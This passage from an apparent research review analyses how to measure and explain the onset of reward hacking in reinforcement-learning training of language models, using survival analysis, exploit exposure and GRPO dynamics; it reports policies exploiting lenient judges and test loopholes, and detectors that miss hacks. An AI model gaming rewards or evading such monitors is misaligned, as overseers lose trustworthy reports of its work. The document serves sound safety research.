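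The paper uses odds ratios to explain why some biases take longer to find. For the first 60 steps, the researchers divide the odds that a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) contains the feature by the odds that any other answer does. If 10% of good answers and 17% of the others contain self-praise, the ratio is (10/90) ÷ (17/83), or about 0.54. Within each dataset, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset, probably because when a feature often appears in good answers, GRPO reinforces it along with them.

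This account is plausible, but six runs are little evidence for it, and the runs with other bonus sizes fit it badly. With α at 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while the word bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio (0.79) and a much earlier onset (step 133). The order is also wrong with α at 1.0. The paper still says that the relationship holds for every bonus size. The two biases come from different datasets, which may explain the mismatch.

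The two self-praise runs started hacking last but lost the most skill. On HealthBench, the model trained with the self-praise bonus finished at 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the model trained without a planted bias and 43.2 for the tone run, which began hacking at step 68.

### Steps, rollouts and other clocks

All these delays are measured in training steps, but a step can be almost any size, and the word itself is ambiguous. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) distinguishes the batch used for one gradient update from the batch collected in one round of sampling. A run that samples 1,024 rollouts and splits them into four updates takes four steps if a step is an update, but only one if a step is a round of sampling.

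The next table compares four idealised runs with invented figures. In each, the clock stops at takeover.

| Run | Rollouts per step | Learning rate | Steps | Rollouts | KL distance | Problems solved honestly before takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 256 | 1 | 100 | 25,600 | 20 | 30% |
| Double batch | 512 | 1.4 | 50 | 25,600 | 20 | 30% |
| Half learning rate | 256 | 0.5 | 200 | 51,200 | 20 | 30% |
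| Constraint that hinders only the exploit | 256 | 1 | 200 | 51,200 | 80 | 40% |

Doubling the batch size halves the delay measured in steps but leaves it unchanged in rollouts. Halving the learning rate doubles the delay on both measures, and only the last two columns distinguish that run from the one with a useful constraint.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, found the batch-size effect in real training. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO until it scored 77% on competition mathematics. This took 120 updates with 1,024 responses per update, and 60, 30 and 15 updates with two, four and eight times as many responses per update, so all four runs used 122,880 responses in total. They conclude that comparing runs after equal numbers of updates is inappropriate.

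The match depends on raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses. The match also broke down at the two largest batch sizes, which needed 60% more. These figures describe honest learning, and hacking may scale differently. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts per prompt can make takeover happen after fewer training steps. But going from 16 rollouts per prompt to 64 quadruples the rollouts in each step, so takeover happens after fewer total rollouts only if it takes less than a quarter as many steps.

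Counting rewarded exploits separates how long the first exploit takes to appear from how readily exploitation spreads afterwards. In one of Lyu and colleagues' test runs, with a judge built to accept any answer outside the required box, exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 rewarded exploits. In six runs with other judges, it began between steps 40 and 60, after 378 to 670 rewarded exploits. The first policy looks the most resistant when measured in steps but the least when measured in rewarded exploits, probably because it rarely produced the exploit at first but needed little reinforcement once it did. Because a count of rewarded exploits can't measure the wait for the first one, a second clock is also needed.

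Compute, in processor hours or money, is a poor basis for comparing constraints, although developers have to budget for it. In Li and colleagues' runs, 122,880 responses took 11.9 hours with the smallest of four batch sizes and 8.4 hours with the largest, on the same hardware. Hacking can also change how much compute a step takes. Lyu and colleagues' runs took 2.7 hours when an exploit took over and shortened the answers, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise.

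KL distance from the reference policy corrects for a slow learning rate, and researchers often plot over-optimisation against it. But in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, so doubling the steps gave about four times the distance, as in the last row of the invented table. The paper's formulas use the square root of the distance, which makes delays easier to compare.

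The same paper warns against using KL distance to compare different optimisation methods, because they reach the same gain at very different distances. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. KL distance is an especially awkward clock for judging a KL penalty, since the penalty acts directly on that distance. If the penalty holds the distance fixed, the clock stops while training continues.

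The remaining clock, true-reward progress, can give a very different result from counting steps. Deng and colleagues chose four orderings of their training problems that delayed takeover by an average of 96.6% in steps, but honest accuracy before takeover was only 4.7% higher, in relative terms, than with the ordinary orderings. This clock requires a trustworthy true reward, and it can run backwards when hacking erodes honest skill. Using the best true reward reached before the event avoids the second problem.

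Training steps are good enough for comparing constraints tested with the same batch size and learning rate. Comparisons between training recipes should use rollouts. Both kinds of comparison should also report the true reward when the exploit occurs, to reveal constraints that delay it only by slowing learning.

### Exploits that nobody notices

Any exploit that the detector misses makes the constraints look more resistant than they are. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested a monitor based on GPT-5.4 on transcripts of agents hacking computer tasks. When the monitor could see the agents' reasoning, it caught 82% of the hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When it could see only their actions and the results, it caught 44%.

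Suppose a team used each version to detect takeover in a training run, with the same error rates. The first would flag half the rollouts when about 58% were actually hacks, so it would date takeover a little late. The second would never detect takeover, because it would flag only 44% of rollouts even if all of them were hacks.

Detectors' error rates also vary with the kind of exploit. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models as detectors on examples from six public datasets. The best were right more than 93% of the time overall. But for the four strongest models with full results, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in two datasets of long transcripts with tool use than in the rest. The datasets differ in many other ways, so tool use may not be the cause. If a constraint shifts a policy from exploits that the detector catches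 to ones it misses, the measured delay will grow even though the policy hacks just as much.

Detectors miss some hacks by misinterpreting them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models often classified degenerate solutions as poor engineering rather than hacks. They also tended not to flag a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. Infrequent sampling can also lead to misses. In CHERRL, two simple monitors read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and raised no alert in any of the three hacked HealthBench runs.

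False alarms have the opposite effect. The weakest detector that Quan and colleagues tested flagged 35% of clean outputs, so with a 30% threshold it would register onset before training began. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the rise from step 0, which removes any constant rate of false alarms. Their automatic detectors agreed with human labels on all 150 outputs in a blind check. But they recognise only the 14 known families, and a larger model might find an exploit outside them.

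### A minimum report

None of these papers proposes a common format for reporting delays. At a minimum, anyone who publishes one should state:

- the event, and which outputs count towards it, including failed attempts and exploits in answers that also solve the task;
- the threshold, any smoothing, and how far the result moves under a looser and a stricter threshold;
- the detector, with its rates of misses and false alarms on outputs from the same kind of training;
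- the clock, with the learning rate and the number of rollouts and updates per step, so that readers can convert it;
- the length of training, and how many runs ended before the event;
- the number of runs, and how much the delay varied between them.

Training length is easy to leave out, but readers need it to tell whether a recorded onset is just the final step. Deng and colleagues assign the final step to any run that never reaches t50, so a takeover recorded at that step may not have happened. The number of runs also matters because the onset can vary by chance. CHERRL gives one onset for each setting, so the gap between steps 68 and 91 on HealthBench could disappear with a different random seed.

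A complete entry, again with invented figures, might read: "We counted a takeover when hacks made up half of training rollouts, averaged over five steps. We identified hacks by running the original tests, which missed 2 of 200 hand-checked hacks and flagged no honest answers. The median time to takeover was 25,600 rollouts, or 100 steps of one update each, at a learning rate of 0.00007. The median was 90 steps with a 40% threshold and 115 with a 60% threshold. Of ten runs of 200 steps each, eight had a takeover, between steps 70 and 160, and two had none. Median honest accuracy before takeover was 30%."

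## Estimating the delay from a handful of training runs

When a training run ends before the policy starts to hack, researchers know only that the delay was longer than the run. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still well. Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010), in *Censoring in Clinical Trials*, point out that the usual ways of averaging survival times don't work in this case. Researchers can use survival analysis instead, which requires recording the step at which each run started to show hacking or ended, and which of the two happened.

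### Censored runs and the survival curve

In an invented example, ten runs of 400 steps each are identical except for the random seed. Reward hacking begins in six of them, at steps 90, 120, 150, 180, 240 and 310, and does not appear in the other four. Statisticians call those four runs censored, because their delays are longer than 400 steps by an unknown amount.

If a researcher drops the censored runs, the remaining six have a mean delay of 182 steps and a median of 165. Both figures are too low because the dropped runs are the ones that went longest without hacking. The error grows as constraints improve. If nine runs had finished without hacking and the tenth had hacked at step 90, dropping the nine would give a mean delay of 90 steps.

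The survival curve, S(t), uses all ten runs. It is Littlewood and colleagues' security function under another name: the probability that a run gets past step t without an onset. The standard way to estimate it is a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. The curve starts at 1 and drops at each onset:

S after the onset = S before it × (1 − d/n)

Here n is the number of runs still under observation just before that step, and d is the number whose onset occurs at that step. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that each patient counts for as long as he or she is known to be free of the event. A run that stops early likewise counts until it stops. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a hardware fault ends one of the four clean runs at step 200.

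| Onset step | Runs under observation | S after the onset | Runs under observation, with the fault | S after the onset, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 120 | 9 | 0.80 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 8 | 0.70 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 180 | 7 | 0.60 | 7 | 0.60 |
| 240 | 6 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 310 | 5 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.36 |

If every clean run lasts the full 400 steps, S is the share of runs without an onset so far. If the fault ends a clean run early, each later onset lowers S by more because fewer runs remain.

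The Kaplan–Meier median is the first step at which the curve falls to 0.5 or below, which here is step 240. It exists only if the curve falls that far. If only four of the ten runs had hacked, we could conclude only that the median was above step 400.

The restricted mean, which always exists, is the average number of steps without an onset, counting each run only up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 400 steps, it is (90 + 120 + 150 + 180 + 240 + 310 + 4 × 400) ÷ 10 = 269, which is also the area under the survival curve up to step 400. The figure means little unless the limit is stated, because longer runs with a higher limit could have raised it.

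These estimates are rough. With ten runs, a 95% confidence interval for the median extends from step 120 to beyond step 400. The interval for the share of runs that would complete 400 steps without an exploit is 12% to 74%. Real runs also vary. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, medians from five runs differed from those of five other runs by about 24% on average.

Deng and colleagues record the final step as the takeover time for runs that never reach takeover, which doesn't affect the median as long as more than half of the runs reach it. On one of their eight test recipes, which used less than half the usual learning rate, the simulator and the five real runs both predicted the median with an error of exactly zero. This would be expected if nearly every run was recorded as a takeover at the final step, but it would be a strange coincidence if the onsets varied by chance. In the first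 case, the zero errors only reflect the length of the runs, and including them makes the average errors look smaller.

Survival analysis also requires that the event has not already happened when training starts. In one of Wong and colleagues' environments, a model answers medical questions and earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The model sometimes did this before training, so there was no clear onset. For that environment, they compare rates of hacking instead of counting runs.

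### How little a clean record proves

If p is the share of such runs that would hack within 400 steps, the chance that all ten finish clean is (1 − p)^10. This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So even if all ten runs finish clean, up to 26% of such runs could still hack within 400 steps, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

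Putting an upper bound on the hazard (the chance that a run still clean starts reward hacking at the next step) requires one more assumption, that the hazard is a constant h. Only the total amount of training then matters. Ten runs of 400 steps make 4,000 steps in total, and the chance that all ten runs are clean is e^(−4,000h). That chance falls to 5% at h ≈ 3.0 ÷ 4,000, so if all ten are clean, the upper bound on the hazard at 95% confidence is about 0.00075 per step.

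A hazard of 0.00075 per step gives a median delay of about 925 steps. A run of 400 steps would have a 26% chance of hacking, the same bound as before, and a run of 4,000 steps would have a 95% chance. A developer who sees no hacking in ten short runs therefore can't rule out that hacking is likely in a run ten times as long.

### Why the hazard changes during training

A constant hazard is a better assumption for the time to the first rewarded exploit than for the time to takeover. Each reward makes the exploit more common, so the hazard of takeover starts close to zero and rises after the first successes. If that hazard were constant, 4,000 runs of one step each would tell us as much about takeover as ten runs of 400 steps, which is wrong because no exploit goes from rare to dominant in one step.

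The first three runs that Wong and colleagues published fit this description, with hacks overtaking correct answers at roughly steps 80 to 100. If the hazard were constant and the mean delay were 90 steps, 43% of takeovers would happen in the first 50 steps and only 8% between steps 80 and 100, so three runs in a row would hardly ever land in that range.

A later experiment separates the wait for the first hack from the time hacking takes to spread. Wong and colleagues compared their usual reward, given only for passing every test, with one that gives partial credit for each test passed. With partial credit, hacking set in slightly later because it took longer to take off after the first hack, which came no later than usual. The updates also reinforced the first 50 hacks in each run less strongly, probably because partial credit had raised the average score of the other answers. The overall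 delay was not statistically significant, so the experiment suggests a possible mechanism but does not establish that partial credit delays hacking.

The hazard can also fall late in a run. The policy may have become good enough at the task that hacks no longer earn much more reward than its other attempts, and the runs that are still clean may be the ones that were never likely to hack. Wong and colleagues also use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate over the run, so late updates are less able to spread an exploit.

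In Clark and colleagues' medical examples, the hazard is roughly constant for healthy people, rises over time for leukaemia patients, and falls for patients recovering from surgery. For tuberculosis patients it rises and then falls, which is probably the closest match for takeover. If the hazard has that shape, 400 steps without a takeover limit how high it could have been during those steps, but they aren't reliable evidence about the next 400. A team that can run 4,000 steps in total should prefer a few long runs if it fears late takeovers, and many short runs if it fears that hacking starts early in a small share of runs.

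### Early percentiles

Half of all runs hack before the median, so the median is a poor guide to how long a developer can safely train. Deng and colleagues also predict the 20th percentile of takeover times, the step that 80% of runs pass without a takeover. They penalise an overestimate four times as heavily as an equal underestimate, since a developer who trusts an overestimate may still be training when a takeover happens.

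In the ten invented runs, the 20th percentile is step 120. The team could have stopped every run at that step and still made this estimate, using 1,200 run-steps instead of 4,000. The estimate also doesn't depend on what the censored runs would have done later.

The estimate is weak because it rests on only the two earliest onsets. There is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that all ten runs start hacking after the true 20th percentile, so even the earliest onset, at step 90, is not a lower limit on that percentile with 95% confidence. With 14 runs, the chance falls to about 4%. A stricter limit, such as one on the step that 99% of runs get past, would take 299 runs at the same confidence.

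### Comparing two constraints

Suppose the ten invented runs used one constraint and ten more runs used another. Of the second ten, three have onsets, at steps 170, 230 and 350, and seven are clean. The second constraint looks better, with three onsets against six. The log-rank test measures how easily such a difference could arise by chance.

At each onset, the test calculates the expected number of onsets in each group if the constraints were equally good. At step 90, ten runs in each group are under observation, so the expected number is 0.5 for each. At step 120, nine runs remain with the first constraint and ten with the second, so the expected number for the first group is 9/19, or 0.47. Over all nine onsets, the expected totals are 3.8 for the first constraint and 5.2 for the second, while the actual totals are 6 and 3. If the constraints were equally good, a gap at least this large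 would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

The same totals give an estimated hazard ratio of (3 ÷ 5.2) ÷ (6 ÷ 3.8) ≈ 0.37. At any given step, a run that is still clean would be 63% less likely to start hacking with the second constraint than with the first. That would be a large improvement, but twenty runs are too few to rule out luck. By a standard formula, a team would need about 31 onsets for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, or about 70 runs if 45% of them hack. Wong and colleagues' runs took 8 to 12 GPU-hours each, so the comparison would take 560 to 840 GPU-hours, even with a model of only four billion parameters.

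The Cox model estimates hazard ratios when several things differ between runs. In its simplest form it is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where h₀(t) is the hazard without the constraint, x is 1 for runs with the constraint and 0 for the others, and e^β is the hazard ratio. The baseline h₀(t) can have any shape, so the model doesn't need a constant hazard. It does assume that the constraint multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout the run. A constraint that only postpones hacking breaks this assumption, because it lowers the hazard early on and leaves more of the hacking for later.

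The factors in a Cox model can also change with time. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses such a model to study AI agents that come across benchmark answers while searching the web. The event is the agent's first correct answer, and the hazard can jump from the turn at which a leak occurs. A study of training could treat the first rewarded exploit like the leak and measure how much it raises the hazard of takeover.

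A Cox model needs more events for each factor it includes, and Lyu and colleagues fit one only when they have at least ten events per factor. Their 33 main runs with seeded exploits had 12 first onsets, enough for a single factor. They used exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of a run, which had a hazard ratio of 10.5 for each unit of its logarithm. The 24 core runs alone had seven first onsets, too few to fit the model. Even 12 may overstate the evidence, since all 33 runs began from three fine-tuned policies and runs that share a starting point are likely to behave alike.

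### Competing exploits and abandoned runs

When an environment has several loopholes, one exploit can crowd out the rest. Lyu and colleagues describe their runs as winner-take-all, with one or at most two onsets in each. To estimate the hazard of one exploit, they treat a run as censored at the onset of another.

Censoring runs that another exploit has taken over works for estimating hazards, but it can mislead anyone who turns those hazards into probabilities. Suppose exploit A takes over five of ten runs at step 100, exploit B takes over two others at step 200, and the last three stay clean. B took over 20% of the runs. But if a researcher censors the five runs that A took over, only five are under observation at step 200, and the Kaplan–Meier method puts B's share at 40%.

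The 40% is an estimate of how often B would take over if somebody fixed loophole A, and it holds only if A's presence doesn't affect B's chances before A takes over. The direct test is to fix A and train again. Lyu and colleagues did this in two runs by rejecting every answer that used the exploit that had taken over. A different exploit took over each time, and onset came only 10 and 20 steps later. In one run, it was not the exploit they had predicted.

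Counting any exploit as the event is usually safer for judging a constraint. Clark and colleagues make a similar recommendation for cancer trials, where they consider death from any cause a more robust endpoint than death from a particular disease because doctors can get the cause wrong. Counting any exploit also means that a constraint is not rated better for replacing one exploit with another, provided that both can be detected using the true reward.

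Runs that stop for other reasons can also distort the result. Clark and colleagues warn that the standard methods are valid only if censored patients are as likely to have the event later as the patients who remain. Hardware faults should meet this condition because they occur regardless of what the policy is doing. Stopping a run because its reward has jumped suspiciously violates the condition, since the run was probably about to hack, and censoring it makes the constraint look better than it is.

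A run can also collapse, meaning that the policy begins to return useless answers, such as code that makes no attempt at the problem or pages of blank space. This happened in 12 of the 670 runs that Wong and colleagues trained. They count these runs as hacking because most of the collapses were a way to escape an added penalty. But two occurred with partial credit and no such penalty, and in one of those the environment had no loophole.

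How collapsed runs are counted can change the result noticeably. If the run that stopped at step 200 in the table had collapsed, the share of runs that hack within 400 steps would be 70% with the collapse counted as hacking, 64% with the run censored, and 60% with collapse as a separate outcome. Censoring is the hardest to defend because it requires assuming that a collapsed policy would otherwise have gone on training like the rest.

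### Delay or prevention

Clark and colleagues give the example of a trial of 164 lung cancer patients, some of whom had chemotherapy as well as radiotherapy. The median time to relapse was 402 days with chemotherapy and 232 days without it, and the hazard ratio was 0.58. They conclude that the treatment "may be preventing or delaying relapse". A hazard ratio cannot distinguish prevention from delay, either in this trial or in tests of training constraints. If every unconstrained run hacks at around step 90 and every constrained run at around step 180, a log-rank test on ten runs of each will show a clear difference, even though the constraint delayed hacking without preventing it in any run.

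The survival curve falls to zero late if the constraint only delays hacking, but levels off above zero if it prevents hacking in some runs. Four idealised cases show how much of this difference short runs can hide.

| Invented case | Hacked by step 400 | Mean restricted to 400 steps | Hacked by step 800 | Mean restricted to 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint: all runs hack at step 90 | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
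| Pure delay: all runs hack at step 180 | 100% | 180 | 100% | 180 |
| Partial prevention: 60% hack at step 160, the rest never | 60% | 256 | 60% | 416 |
| Long delay: 60% hack at step 160, the rest at step 600 | 60% | 256 | 100% | 336 |

With pure delay, the restricted mean is 90 steps above the unconstrained one at either limit. With partial prevention, the gap is 166 steps at the first limit and 326 at the second, and it keeps growing as the runs continue. Reporting the restricted mean at two limits is therefore a simple check for prevention. However, measurements up to step 400 cannot distinguish partial prevention from the long delay.

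Wong and colleagues measure hacking at the end of training, because its onset varies from run to run. They trained ten runs per condition, each long enough for hacking to settle if it was going to occur. For the coding problems, this meant 400 steps, or about six and a half passes through the training set. They count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers or the policy collapses.

In their experiment, easier problems delayed hacking and appear to have prevented it in some runs. They built training sets of 992 problems each, on which the untrained model scored 20% (hard), 38% (medium) and 49% (easy). All ten ordinary runs on the hard set ended up hacking, compared with six of the ten on the easy set. Hacking also began 70 steps later on average with the easy problems. The paper suggests that more frequent correct answers give training something other than hacking to reinforce.

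Slower learning could also explain this if the four clean runs needed more time, so Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easy runs. By step 800, the rate of hacking on a fixed set of test problems had hardly changed in any of the ten runs, and the averages were the same. If the hazard of the first 400 steps had continued, each of the four clean runs would have had a 60% chance of hacking in the next 400. All four would then have stayed clean only about 3% of the time, so the hazard had almost certainly fallen.

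Why it fell is less certain. The policy may have settled into honest solutions, as Wong and colleagues believe. Or the learning rate may have been too low for the policy to change much in either direction. The cosine schedule would have made the updates small by step 400, and the paper doesn't give the learning rate for the additional steps. Repeating the extension with the learning rate restored to its earlier level would show which explanation is right.

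Part of the 70-step delay may come from the definition of onset, which requires hacks to outnumber correct answers. Easier problems produce more correct answers, so the same growth in hacking would meet that definition later. The average onset also excludes runs that never hacked, unless someone assigns them an onset step. If onset came at step 90 on the hard set and at step 160 in the six easy runs that hacked, the restricted means over 400 steps would be 90 and 256, as in the table. The gain would then be 166 steps, more than twice the difference between the average onsets.

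Variation between runs is a good reason to train more of them, but not to discard the timing. Hacking in six runs out of ten, compared with ten out of ten, is weak evidence by itself. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, gives a 9% chance of a difference at least that large if the two sets were equally prone to hacking. The difference in when hacking began was much clearer (p < 0.001), though that comparison may include runs with added safeguards as well as ordinary ones.

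The levelling-off is also known only up to the step where the runs ended. Four clean runs over 400 additional steps are compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 53% of such runs hacking in a further 400. Wong and colleagues lacked the resources to extend their other runs, so the final share for every other condition was measured at step 400, or at step 200 in an environment where hacking began sooner. The delay and the final share both come from the same censored data. Someone training for 400 steps benefits equally from partial prevention and from the long delay in the table, but at 800 steps only partial prevention still keeps any runs clean.

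## How training finds an exploit and spreads it

An exploit takes over a training run only if four things happen: the policy produces it, the reward function scores it well, the update favours it over the other answers to the same prompt, and the exploit spreads to prompts where the policy has never produced it. A constraint can delay takeover by interfering with any of these steps.

### The wait for the first exploit

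Let p be the policy's propensity for an exploit, meaning the share of its rollouts that contain the exploit before training begins, and let N be the number of rollouts per step. The average wait for first appearance is about

1 ÷ (N × p) steps

as long as N × p is well below 1. With 256 rollouts a step, an exploit with a propensity of one in 10,000 takes about 39 steps to appear, and one with a propensity of one in a million takes about 3,900. Luck makes a large difference. At one in 10,000, about one run in twenty would produce the exploit within two steps, and another one in twenty would go 117 steps without it.

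The formula assumes that training doesn't change the propensity until the exploit appears, but learning to solve the task honestly can raise or lower it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. They repeated the experiment with many phrases and recorded whether each one tended to occur in correct or incorrect answers. Even the rarer phrases spread if they tended to occur in correct answers, because training reinforced both together. Rarer phrases that tended to occur in incorrect answers faded and did no harm. CHERRL's odds ratios show the same pattern, though less clearly.

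Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that an answer with zero starting probability stays at zero in their model of GRPO. A language model gives almost any text some probability, but an exploit with a probability of one in a trillion would take almost four billion steps to appear, on average. The language model would have to learn such an exploit another way, such as from worked examples, which is how Khalifa and colleagues' models picked up their hacks.

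### Exposure

When an exploit fails to earn reward, the update usually makes it rarer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes a case in which the policy's early attempts to tamper with its evaluator failed and it backed off, but it later succeeded. The survey also finds that random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can trigger on purpose can stall or destroy learning. Random errors do less harm because the policy cannot learn to reproduce them.

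Exposure, the measure that Lyu and colleagues use to predict onset, combines the first two conditions:

exposure = N × p × the chance that the reward accepts the exploit

In one run, the policy produced one fake answer in 2.13% of rollouts, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. With 256 rollouts per step, that answer's exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded exploits per step. The judge accepted a second fake answer 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.6% of rollouts, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the first answer, with onset at step 60.

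The experiment covered 14 families of fake answer to maths problems and seven judge models. Before training, the researchers measured each judge's false-positive rate for each family, the share of 471 problems on which it accepted the fake answer as correct. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely produced these answers on its own, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing about a quarter of them with fake answers. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three random seeds so that the exploits the policy produced most often were not always the ones the judges accepted most often.

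The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each and had no KL penalty. Three used a policy that had seen no fake answers. Exploitation reached onset in 12 runs, and exposure had correctly predicted the first exploit in all 12. Six further runs used policies fine-tuned with only two kinds of fake answer, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose the pairs so that exposure would predict a different first exploit from propensity or from the false-positive rate.

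| Predictor, measured before training | First exploit named, main runs | First exploit named, two-exploit runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's propensity | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pattern the policy exploited scores higher than one it didn't, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures come from the 24 core runs, which used four of the judges. By AUROC, exposure is only slightly better than the false-positive rate, probably because the judges rejected many of the fake answers almost every time, so the false-positive rate is enough to rule those out. Exposure does much better at choosing among the exploits that remain.

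A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether policies would exploit it (AUROC 0.379). One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one.

Exposure also predicted the timing of onset. Across the 12 first onsets, the slope of log onset step against log exposure was −1.03, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the delay. By onset, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded exploits. With a hazard ratio of 10.5, a pattern with 2.7 times the exposure of another was about ten times as likely to reach onset at any given step. In the two-exploit runs, onset came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but still inside the 90% window the researchers had recorded in advance.

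Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that exposure is not always enough for an exploit to spread. They chose phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's answers, so with 256 rollouts a step, each phrase should have earned at least a dozen rewards per step. That is far more than most of Lyu and colleagues' exploits earned, yet some phrases faded. Perhaps a phrase inside a long answer is harder to reinforce than a fake answer with nothing else in it, because the update also reinforces everything around the phrase.

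The experiment's small scale also limits the findings. Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy on problems with whole-number answers and looked only for known exploits. The fine-tuning also kept propensities within a fairly narrow range. In an ordinary model, propensities could differ by many orders of magnitude and might then matter more than they did here.

### Why exploitation came only on hard prompts

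The policy began exploiting in 12 of the 21 fine-tuned runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The untrained model had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. GRPO reinforces an answer in proportion to its advantage, the gap between its reward and the group's average, which the standard form of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1, an accepted answer has an advantage of

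√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the exploit is the only accepted answer, its advantage is 2.47. If seven of the eight are accepted, it is 0.35.

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. Part of this difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to progress on the hardest and easiest prompts (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Without the division, the advantage would still be more than twice as large on hard problems.

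Rejected exploits widen the gap further. On average, training makes an exploit more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts an exploit 61% of the time, training will reinforce it on hard problems, where other answers pass about 21% of the time, but make it slightly rarer on easy problems, where they pass about 64% of the time. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, exposure favoured an exploit that the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely above the 26% for ordinary answers, and the exploit never spread. When they adjusted exposure for this effect, its AUROC on the core runs rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

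The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. A different kind of experiment supports the difficulty explanation. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) resumed training on the LeetCode tasks with the `run_tests()` loophole from a point where 24% of rollouts were hacks. They were limited to checking a third of the passing answers against the real tests. When they started with the groups that had the fewest passes, hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order, 36% to 52% of rollouts were still hacks at the end. Starting with the groups that had the fewest passes helped only if a caught hack scored well below an ordinary failure. When the two scored the same, the choice of groups made no difference.

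Difficulty would also help explain why easier problems delayed hacking in Wong and colleagues' experiments. CATCH, a testbed for reward hacking in coding by Wang, Jia and colleagues (September 2026), seems to support this explanation. Lyu and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model's propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

### How the habit spreads

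In the six two-exploit runs, onset came by step 60, before the policy had seen every training problem. The researchers also measured onset on 100 problems not used for training, which showed that the policy had learned to apply the exploit to new problems rather than just memorising where it worked. The exploit can spread this way because every prompt uses the same weights, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. Deng and colleagues model this spread between prompts to predict takeover.

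Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, since answers that score above the average become more common. In their simplest model, with two kinds of answer to one prompt, the favoured kind grows at a rate proportional to

x²(1 − x)²

where x is its current share. When an exploit is rare, doubling its share roughly quadruples its growth. If an exploit starts at 0.1% and its advantage over other answers stays constant, the equation implies that about 98% of the time to takeover passes before it reaches 5% of answers. It also implies that the delay is almost inversely proportional to the starting share, which fits the slope that Lyu and colleagues measured. A real run has many prompts and changing advantages, so the 98% is only a rough guide. But it could explain why most CHERRL runs showed a long quiet period and then a sharp rise.

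Reward hacking can spread beyond the training task. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on their number puzzle, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for its coding version. The hacks also differed in kind from those in the puzzle.

Honest skill can spread in the same way, and may do so fast enough to stop the exploit. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a Python function contains a bug. A model that calls the function correct always earns a reward of b, because the grader doesn't check that answer. A model that reports a bug earns r, but only if it also gives an input on which the function fails. If the function does have a bug, calling it correct is a bluff that always pays. Leaving other prompts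 aside, GRPO should favour honesty when

success rate of honest attempts × r > b

One model found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. The researchers tested this threshold in seven conditions, using code, logic puzzles and school maths. No run that began above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time.

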